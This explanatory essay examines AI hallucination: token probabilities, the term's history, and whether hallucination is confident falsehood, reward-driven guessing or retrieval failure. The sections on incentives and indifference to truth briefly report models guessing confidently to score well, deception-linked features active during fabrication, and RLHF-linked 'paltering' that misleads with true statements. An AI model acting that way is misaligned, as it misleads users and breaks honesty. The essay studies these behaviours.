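# Is AI hallucination a factual error, a retrieval failure or a probability mismatch?

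## How a language model comes to state something, and what people call hallucination

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one, and so do agents, which are programs that browse websites or edit code for a user. These systems sometimes produce things that have no basis, such as a wrong birthday for a person, a citation to a paper nobody wrote, or a click on a web button that doesn't exist. People call this hallucination. In its loosest sense, the word means fluent output that invents something, whatever the cause. Researchers mostly agree on the examples but disagree about what kind of failure they are. Knowing how a model comes to state something makes that disagreement easier to follow.

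### From probabilities to a sentence

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of tens of thousands. A model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token on the list comes next. A sampling program then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this choice to throwing a dart at random at a line divided into segments, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. If the most likely token has probability 0.45, the dart still lands on a different token 55% of the time. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries.

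Deployed chatbots adjust the probabilities before picking a token. A setting called temperature makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, or the reverse. A second setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 90 or 95%. Without some such trimming, long texts go wrong by chance alone. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step. Over 500 tokens, the model is then almost certain to pick at least one, and everything after it builds on that stray word. Trimming addresses this problem, but not falsehoods to which the model assigns a high probability.

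A model can assign high probability to falsehoods because of how it is trained. Developers first train it on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the tokens that came next in the text receive higher probability. The result is a base model, which only predicts text. No term in this training objective refers to the world, as Aboulalaâ stresses, so a false sentence can receive high probability if it resembles what people write. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example dialogues and rewards for preferred responses.

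Post-training also changes how reliable the model's probabilities are. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes this decline as a general pattern, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that it occurs even when accuracy improves. The chat format seems to be part of the cause, since assistant models assign more confidence to an answer when it appears as their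 own output than when the user supplies it.

### The probability of a wording and the probability of a claim

Multiple choice is simpler than open conversation, where an answer runs over many tokens and its string probability can differ from its claim probability. String probability is the probability a model assigns to an exact sequence of words, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Claim probability is the probability that a sentence's claim is true, however it is worded.

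A model asked which country in North America has the most people might give "the United States" a probability of 22%, "USA" 20%, "United States of America" 18% and "Canada" 30% (these numbers are invented). The true answer has a total probability of 60%, twice that of "Canada", but this is split among three wordings. "Canada" has only one usual wording, so it is the most probable string, and a program that prints the top string prints a false answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect in GPT-3, an early large model. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" when those are the options, but gives "Canada" the higher probability when "USA" is replaced with the rare "U.S. of A."

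One fix is to count different wordings of the same answer together. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on this measure, while many assistant models were overconfident.

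This result softens Aboulalaâ's warning that calibration about "this token comes next" entails nothing about "this assertion is true". The warning is logically correct, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that in practice a base model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could lower its training loss by moving some probability off its most likely answer, and that training tends to find such easy improvements. Their argument applies only if the model can predict its own answer before generating the first word of it. On maths problems, where models wrote out their reasoning before answering, calibration broke down and the base models were underconfident.

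The raw probability of a single sentence is a much poorer guide to truth, because a low probability may reflect either a doubtful claim or unusual wording. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. String likelihood ranked a true English statement above a false one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the average over all eight languages was 64%. When they rescaled the likelihoods to run from 0 to 1, as confidence scores do, the results differed from the actual rate of truth by about 30 percentage points. Their own score compares the probability of the same sentence under two prompts, one announcing a factual statement and the other a non-factual one, so that the effects of rare words and odd phrasing can cancel. This reduced the gap to under 12 points, though the English ranking rose only to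 78%.

### What the word has meant

The term "hallucination" came into language research through machine translation. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work from 2019 in which small changes to an input sentence produced translations unrelated to the source. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also studied two kinds that arise without changes to the input: "detached" outputs, which have no connection in meaning to the source, and "oscillatory" ones, which repeat a phrase. They could produce both by adding particular kinds of noise to the training data. Hallucination in this sense had little to do with truth, since a translation can be a true sentence and still be unrelated to the source.

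Research on summarization still defined hallucination relative to a source, and divided it into two kinds. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the document, as when a summary garbled an article's terms into "Former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document lacks. The year "2016", for example, appeared in both a model's summary and the human-written reference summary. It may well have been right, but it still counts as a hallucination because a reader could not get it from the document.

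Then people began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, and "hallucination" came closer to meaning "false". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) was part of this change. It still defines hallucination as content "unfaithful to the provided source content", but Liu and colleagues note that the survey and many later works extend "source" to include general knowledge of the world. *Specifying hallucinations*, an Interconnects newsletter essay from the early chatbot boom, applied the word to anything from factual errors to "unhinged" replies. By 2025 Kalai and colleagues were defining hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and extrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the training data or external reality. So a correct date missing from the document was an extrinsic hallucination in 2020, but is not a hallucination under the 2025 definition.

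With agents, people stretched the word again, to cover actions as well as statements. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user instructs an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and the agent tries to click a Submit button anyway. Its action falsely assumes that the button exists. Sometimes a developer can change the software to match what the agent assumes. The programmer Steve Yegge, whom Simon Willison quotes in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, saw coding agents guess at commands that his tool Beads did not have. He kept adding the commands until nearly every guess was correct.

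Willison also quotes Mike Caulfield, who complained in September 2025 that the term "hallucination" had become "nearly worthless" because people apply it to any error. Willison had already run into this problem in December 2024, when Google's AI overview described a film called *Encanto 2*, with a plot and release date taken from a wiki of fan inventions. When he called this a hallucination, readers objected that the model had done its job by summarising the page it was given. He agreed about the model but applied the label to Google's system as a whole, because it had told people about a film that didn't exist.

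Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the narrower term "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random numbers used in sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib gives the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. Farquhar and colleagues treat a misconception that a model has learned from bad data and repeats every time as a different fault with a different mechanism.

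People who know all the facts can still disagree about whether a sentence is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and then the question of where he lives. The model's output is that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on answering general questions might call it correct. They are checking the sentence against different references, and Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who uses the word "hallucination" should first say which reference they mean.

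### Three wrong birthdays

Kalai and colleagues open their paper with a case that has fewer of these complications. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a state-of-the-art open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. The prompt fixes the format, so each date has only one wording, and the splitting that affected "the United States" can't occur. The prompt also allows abstention, meaning "I don't know" or declining to answer in some other way. Since the three dates differ, the model was probably not repeating one mistake from a web page.

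There are four main accounts of what went wrong. The first is that the model asserted a falsehood with unjustified confidence. The second is that the right date was available, either in the model's internal numbers or in a document it could have searched, and the model failed to retrieve it. The third, the support account, is that training left the model assigning probability to statements outside the support of the true distribution, meaning statements that have zero probability under that distribution. A theorem about facts that occur only once in the training text backs this account. The fourth, the human-impossibility account, is that a model hallucinates when it assigns probability to something people would rule out.

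The last two both describe misplaced probability, but the birthday example shows how much they differ. Kalai was not born on 3 July, so that answer is outside the support of the truth. Yet someone who doesn't know the birthday has no reason to rule out 3 July, though they could rule out 31 February.

What researchers measure depends on which account of hallucination they hold. Counting confident falsehoods requires an answer key and a rule for abstentions. To show a retrieval failure, a researcher has to test whether the model produces the correct date after a hint or when given the right document. The support account requires the probability of every wrong date, including those the sampler never picked, and the human-impossibility account requires asking people. Liu and colleagues wonder what would have been measured if someone claimed to have reduced hallucinations by 40%. Given these accounts,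 it could be any of four things.

The accounts also imply different remedies. Suppose a developer trains the model to answer "I don't know" when someone asks for Kalai's birthday. That fixes the fault if it was confident falsehood. But if retrieval failed, the user still doesn't have the date, and a search tool would have helped more. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about an agent whose picture of a web page leaves out a Submit button that is there. Even if the agent admits it is unsure how to proceed, the task still fails. On the support account, the training helps as far as it moves probability from wrong dates to a reply that names no date. On the human-impossibility account, there was little to fix, since as far as a stranger knows, any of the three dates could have been his birthday.

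## The view that hallucination is confident falsehood

Most people who complain that a chatbot hallucinated mean that it gave them something false as if it were true. The first of the four accounts uses the word in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's main suggestion was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and no reply contained an "I don't know" or a request for more context.

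The case for this account is largely practical. A false answer in a confident tone does harm because the reader has no cue to check it, while "I don't know" does little harm. Anyone with a reliable source can spot the error without knowing what happened inside the model. The account also covers errors about birthdays, citations and web buttons, since each is a false claim.

Confident falsehood differs from poor calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was wrong every time would have a calibration error of zero if it attached 0% confidence to each answer. A model that was always right but had the same 0% confidence would never hallucinate, yet it would have the worst possible calibration error.

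### A definition built on a reference world

To call a claim false, someone has to choose what to check it against. The most detailed definition of this kind comes from Liu and colleagues, who first posted it in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. It has four components:

1. The reference world is the source of truth for the task. Formally, it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules for which states and histories can go together. In practice it may be a document, a database, a web page or a chess program.
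2. The view function picks out the part of that world the model is supposed to have access to when it answers.
3. The conflict policy settles which source wins when sources disagree. For example, a database might override whatever the user typed.
4. The truth function takes a single claim and returns "true", "false" or "unknown", given the reference world and the conflict policy.

An evaluator splits the model's output into claims and applies the truth function to each. If the function returns false for any claim the user can observe, the output is a hallucination. A biography with fifty true statements and one false one therefore counts as a hallucination.

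One example from Liu and colleagues is a summary of a news article. The article reports that TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, missing analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, and that its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply chains for the shortfall. In the model's summary, TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praised its strong performance. The reference world here is the set of facts in the article, which is treated as complete and authoritative. The view function gives the model the whole text, and the conflict policy prevents outside knowledge from overriding it. The revenue figure is true, but the claim that TechCorp exceeded expectations is false, which alone makes the summary a hallucination. Liu and colleagues also mark the praise as false.

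Whether the praise is a hallucination is less obvious, because an executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company. But the rule requires treating the article as complete, so any praise it doesn't mention counts as not having happened. The same rule settles the older dispute about a summary that adds a correct date missing from the document. If the document is complete, the date is false in the reference world and the summary is a hallucination. Without the rule, the date is only unknown, and the summary isn't a hallucination. So people can still disagree about what counts as a hallucination, but the definition makes clear which assumption they disagree about.

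The definition also counts a false claim as a hallucination when the model had no source to consult. In another example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki Murakami, though the winner was Jon Fosse. The view function gives the model nothing because it had no document, but the claim is still false according to the official record.

Liu and colleagues, however, treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true". The hedged claim can fall under their definition only if it is specific enough to be wrong, as "X is 70% likely" would be. This is why the account concerns *confident* falsehood. The Nobel records would not contradict a model that offered Murakami only as a possibility.

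### Why a guess pays

An evaluator can use the definition to decide which outputs to count, but it doesn't explain why a model would answer when it could decline. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

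The formal version of this argument assumes that each question has a finite list of possible answers, and that at least one answer other than an abstention is acceptable. The probabilities of each answer being right then add up to at least one, so at least one answer has a probability above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than declining. A random guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, so a model that guesses can expect about 0.003 points, while one that declines gets none.

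The conclusion changes once wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. The expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, which means that answering pays only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score of an answer 60% likely to be right | Expected score of a random birthday |
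|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 | +0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | −0.995 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

(The 2025 preprint incorrectly gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2. The 2026 version corrects it to 3.) A random guess at a birthday is so unlikely to be right that any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice. An examiner can get the same effect by rewarding abstention instead. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence.

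The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how errors are scored. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, despite giving nearly four times as many false answers. A penalty of about a twelfth of a point per error would reverse the order.

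Such scoring is common. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric puts an unhelpful reply at 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors at 5 or 6, so even there a model may score higher by inventing an answer.

Benchmarks don't train models, though, and Kalai and colleagues accept in OpenAI's summary of their work that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so a method that makes a model admit ignorance more often looks worse. This is plausible, but a survey of benchmarks can't show how much weight developers give them, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model was less accurate on this test.

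### Guesses without shame

Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion from the training process in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes models sound crazy. He compares models to students who haven't studied. Most students will guess at random on a multiple-choice test, but hardly any will write "John Smith" for every name they don't know, although this would occasionally earn a point. Fewer still will invent an essay in which Thomas Edison creates the cotton gin and a historian called John Smith confirms it. Students are too embarrassed to do this, but a model has no such embarrassment, and its training consists of trillions of predictions, many of which can only be guesses. For example, a model completing "I went out with my friend Mr." can do little better than pick a common surname.

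Alexander planned to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", partly because researchers have found that features associated with deception are active when models make things up. Friends talked him out of it. A liar knows a truer answer than the one he gives, but the model often has nothing better than "John Smith", so its output is a "real best guess" with very little chance of being right. He sees this as an alignment problem, in which the model has learned to do what training rewarded rather than what its users want.

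One step in his argument is wrong, or at least applies to the wrong stage of training. Alexander writes that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that a base model doesn't commit to a guess during training. The less probability it gives to the token that comes next, the larger its penalty, which is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the text contains a birthday that the model can't know, and the date is a single token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a penalty of about 5.9. If it puts 99% on 1 January and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates, its average penalty is about 10.5. So this stage of training heavily punishes unjustified confidence. It produces a spread of probability that reflects the model's uncertainty, and the guess happens later, when the sampling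 program picks one date from the spread. The student's incentives fit post-training better, where developers can reward whole answers as right or wrong.

Other readers pointed out that exams can punish guessing too. One, who sets zoology exams, deducts 0.3 points for a wrong answer. By the formula above, answering is then worthwhile above 23% confidence, so blind guessing still gains slightly on average with four options but loses with five.

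### Wrong beliefs or bad incentives

Like Kalai and colleagues, Liu and colleagues count a wrong birthday as a falsehood, but the two groups disagree about which falsehoods are hallucinations. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the term for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong. They exclude planning errors, in which an agent has the right picture but chooses a bad action, and incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training or a prompt has pushed it to. Yet Kalai and colleagues use almost exactly this account of incentives to explain why hallucinations survive post-training. If that explanation is right, Liu and colleagues should not call Kalai's three wrong birthdays hallucinations.

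The formal definition doesn't support that exclusion. The truth function checks what an output claims, so it marks a false date as false whatever produced it. Liu and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it can observe only part of that world. The formal definition is also easier to apply, because an evaluator needs only the output. To apply the exclusion, the evaluator would have to find out what the model had represented internally before it answered.

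The dispute over the word reflects a disagreement about what counts as success. Liu and colleagues hold that an agent that admits it is unsure has still failed at its task. Kalai and colleagues can accept this and still call the admission an improvement, since OpenAI's own guidelines rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

### Indifference to truth

Calling an output a confident falsehood may suggest that the model was aiming at the truth and missed, but Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater deny that it was aiming at the truth at all. They argued in a June 2024 journal article that chatbots produce bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. Their abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, describes the models as "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". Unlike a liar, who has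 to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. Bullshit "need not be false", according to the Frankfurt passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

This last point is the most difficult for the confident-falsehood account. If the same process produces "Haruki Murakami" on one occasion and "Jon Fosse" on another, the false answer isn't a special malfunction. An account that singles out the false answers would then describe only how the model's output compares with the world, not anything distinctive about the model.

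*The Polite Liar* (2025) turns the objection into a claim about incentives. It argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, reinforces fluency, helpfulness and tone but doesn't reward truth ("truth carries no gradient"). That overstates the case, because people who rate answers often notice errors and mark them down, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and related methods made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues make a different argument about incentives, which is that tests do reward truth but penalize a false answer no more than declining to answer.

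*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index". It found that RLHF was associated with greater indifference and with more frequent and more harmful "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. Paltering is a real failure that the confident-falsehood account misses, because every claim in the output is true. This is a reason to use a word other than "hallucination" for it, but it doesn't show that false claims are unimportant.

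The best reply to the philosophical objection is that a statement can be false without anyone aiming at the truth. A misprinted railway timetable gives a false departure time even though the printing press has no aims, and passengers who rely on it miss their train. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, adds that not every language model is inherently indifferent to truth. In her view, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with content it hasn't first assessed for truth, which models can do but suitable guardrails can prevent. A system that estimated its chance of being right, and declined to answer when that chance fell below a threshold, would be making roughly this kind of assessment.

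### A definition without a cause

Another objection is that "confident falsehood" describes a symptom, which can have different causes. Kalai and colleagues report two confident falsehoods from DeepSeek-V3. It got Kalai's birthday wrong, and in ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that never saw the date can't work it out. The letter count can be worked out from the question, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP" rather than as single letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, gets the count right by first spelling the word out. A developer who knew only that both answers were false wouldn't know whether to add data, change how the model reasons or train it to abstain.

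Liu and colleagues largely accept this. They say they aim to settle what counts as a hallucination, and they leave the causes to other work. They can also argue that a definition that assumes no cause is better for comparing causes. In a chess game, for instance, a program can check the claim "White can capture Black's queen in one move" against the board and mark it false if a pawn is in the way. Researchers can then show the model all or only part of the board and see how the number of false claims changes while the position stays the same.

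The incentive argument only partly explains hallucination. It explains why a model gives a date instead of declining, but not why the model lacked the right date. Kalai and colleagues explain that with a separate theorem about errors in base models. The incentive argument also doesn't cover a false answer to which the model assigns near-certain probability, because even a heavy penalty for errors would not make declining the better choice.

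### Predictions about guessing, confidence and abstention

The bare definition doesn't predict when models will go wrong. With the incentive argument added, it predicts that a model will answer when it has little to go on if errors carry no penalty, and that it can hold those answers back when errors are penalized. Kalai and colleagues tested a version of this on GPT-5-mini by telling it with each SimpleQA question that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess. The share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, almost the same as o4-mini's. On balance, only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini's low rate of falsehood under ordinary conditions came mostly from declining to guess rather than from knowing more.

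The guessing explanation implies that the model should give most false answers a low probability, and that these answers should often change between tries, as the three birthdays did. A falsehood that a model repeats every time with high probability would still be a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, but it would be hard to call a guess. If most hallucinations were like that, the definition would still apply, but the guessing explanation would be doubtful.

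A model that knows the penalty *L* for a wrong answer should answer only when its estimated chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), so it should decline more often as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models declined more often at higher stated thresholds, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The derivation assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate, and these models failed at one or the other.

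## The view that hallucination is a failure to retrieve

The incentive argument does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 lacked the right date for Kalai's birthday. On the retrieval account, the system could have retrieved that date but failed to.

This view has two versions. In the external version, the answer is in a document that the system never looks for, misses or misreads. In the internal version, the answer is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but doesn't reach the output.

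### Answers in documents

The external version is popular among people who build search software. The blog of OpenSearch, a search-software project with an obvious interest in this view, describes a 2026 conference talk in which Laysa Uchoa argued that hallucination is "not fundamentally a model problem" but a retrieval problem. On this view, models reason well enough but are given incomplete or irrelevant text.

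*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea by comparing closed-book and open-book settings. A model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* without any documents has to rely on what it absorbed in training. For a more obscure case, it may give a plausible but wrong year. If the system first looks the case up in a legal database and adds the entry to the prompt, the model only has to copy the year. Casetext, a legal software company, promised on this basis that its assistant "does not make up facts". Magesh and colleagues tested similar products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they still hallucinated on at least one query in six.

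Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) found earlier support for the idea in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. When they added search to chatbots, it helped most on topics unlike those in the training data. They suggested that search can supply "what is simply not in the weights".

This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a typical commercial version to see where it goes wrong. Their software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software converts that too and picks out the closest passages. Another language model reranks these by how well they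 match the question, and the best few go into the prompt of the model that writes the answer.

Each of these steps can lose the answer. One passage in their documents explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but the cut had separated it from any mention of the Philippines. For a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search rated this passage as barely relevant, and the model gave a vague reply about location, climate and topography. In another case, the search found a passage with one defendant's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the model. The model then answered that a second defendant, who got four years, had the longer sentence.

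In one of the early designs that Shuster and colleagues describe, a bad search result feeds directly into the answer's probability. The model works out its answer separately for each passage, and the system averages the results, weighted by how relevant the search rated each passage:

P(answer) = sum over passages of P(passage) × P(answer given the question and that passage).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the search gives a weight of 0.7 to a passage about a similarly named court case and 0.3 to a passage about the right one. If the model gives the wrong year a probability of 90% after reading the wrong passage and 0% after reading the right one, the wrong year's overall probability is 63% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 0%).

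But losing the answer doesn't always lead to a hallucination. When the cutting step removed the words "online booking platform" from a passage about a travel company, the model was asked which platform the company had introduced and replied that the passage didn't specify it. A model can also hallucinate when there is no answer to retrieve. Asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018, the model answered that it had raised nothing, though the documents contained no information about this. So a lost passage can explain why the right answer is missing, but something else, such as a tendency to guess, has to explain why the model gives another answer instead.

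### Answers in the weights

The internal version starts from the observation that models sometimes fail on a question but succeed on a close variant. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Boardwalk club, where Oasis played its first gig. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this the reversal curse. The model seems to have stored the fact but gives it only in answer to the first question.

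Researchers have a rough account of how a model brings out a fact, pieced together mostly from experiments on small models. A model processes text in layers, and each token has its own list of numbers, its state, which every layer updates. Two kinds of component do the updating. Attention heads copy information from one token's state to another's. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time, and some researchers describe them as memories in which a pattern in the state (the key) triggers the addition of associated information (the value). Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, summarize the earlier work on storage, and Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar pathway in two of Google's Gemma models. For a question such as "When was the player LeBron James born?", the steps are roughly these:

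1. Early attention heads merge the parts of the name into the state of its last token.
2. Feed-forward layers respond to the merged name by adding stored information about the person.
3. Information about what the question asks for, here a birth date, travels to the last token of the prompt.
4. Later attention heads look back from there to the name, extract the matching attribute and copy it forward.
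5. The model compares the final state with every token in its vocabulary and gives each one a score, from which it computes the probabilities.

The model can lose a fact at any of these steps. Ruscio and Thompson focus on the last one. They looked for cases where a separate program could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers, but the model ultimately ranked a different token first. The ranking depends on the margin, which is the right token's score minus the score of the highest-scoring other token. They split the margin into a baseline, which reflects how the model scores the two tokens on an average prompt, and a contribution from the particular question.

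Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the question favours the right city by 0.8, but the baseline favours a rival by 1.5 because the rival's name is much more common in text. The margin is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, which makes the wrong city about twice as probable as the right one. The model has used its stored information, but the effect was too small to offset the rival's baseline advantage.

Ruscio and Thompson artificially raised the support for the right token to the level typical of a model's successes. Most of the models they studied then started with that token in the majority of their earlier failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Getting a model to start with the right token is evidently much easier than getting it to retrieve the whole fact.

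Calderon and colleagues make the case on a larger scale, without looking inside the models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether a model had stored each one by giving it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete the sentence, or answer a question placed at the same point, more than half the time. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

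Part of that gap may come from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each test and question would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though it could access every fact equally well. Results for the same fact are surely correlated, so the real effect should be smaller. Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry, arguing that one success is enough to show storage, while real knowledge should survive a change in the question's wording or direction. Still, the size of the gap depends partly on how many questions they asked.

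### A signal for familiar names

A model that fails to recall a fact could still say so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers an explanation of why it sometimes doesn't, based on a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model declines by default, because a group of internal components pushes towards a reply that there isn't enough information, whatever the question. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" signal, which suppresses the default and lets the model answer. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate it, so the model declines.

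Under this proposal, a model hallucinates when a name is familiar enough to trigger the signal but the model has stored nothing else about the person. The signal switches off the default refusal, and the model gives a plausible answer.

Ferrando and colleagues connect the signal to retrieval. They propose that when a Gemma model doesn't recognize a name, the attention heads that would extract an attribute attend less to that name. The same signal would affect both whether the model declines to answer and how strongly it retrieves stored information. Both groups support their proposals by showing that turning such signals up or down changes the model's behaviour.

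If DeepSeek-V3 works in a similar way, this could account for the three wrong birthdays. Kalai's name is on many research papers, so the model could easily have recognized it without having stored his date of birth. The error would then lie in the model's check on whether it had the answer, which treated recognizing the name as a sign of knowing the date. That isn't really a failure to retrieve, because the model had no stored date to retrieve.

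### When there is nothing to find

Facts that a model never encountered are the clearest limit on the internal version. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, separates false memorization, where an output conflicts with the training data, from false generalization, where the model wrongly extends a pattern to a case the data didn't cover. Developers can in principle correct false memorization, since the data contains a finite number of facts. Xu argues that false generalization is unavoidable for any system that must handle an open-ended world. He doesn't count outdated knowledge as hallucination. Chang'an was once the capital of China, and a system that still gives it as the capital has correctly retrieved what it learned.

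The 95–98% figure doesn't remove this limit. Calderon and colleagues chose facts from Wikipedia because developers are likely to train on it, and they acknowledge that the results may not apply to other sources. A model may not have stored a private person's birthday or the contents of a company's contracts.

Search can supply many such facts, but only if someone has written them down. Magesh and colleagues point out that a legal question may be new, so no set of documents settles it. Even when the relevant documents exist, finding text on the right subject may not be enough. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, answered one question with the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A search that compares wording can easily return a famous precedent that is no longer law.

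Other questions need inference. If a model is asked whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled, an example from Liu and colleagues, a document might help with parts of the answer, but the model has to work out the rest. They accept that search substantially reduces hallucination when the truth consists of separate facts in documents, but argue that it barely helps when the truth is the current state of a program or a web page. Declining to answer isn't always right either. Xu describes a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. It shouldn't reply "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2, even though it has never stored that answer.

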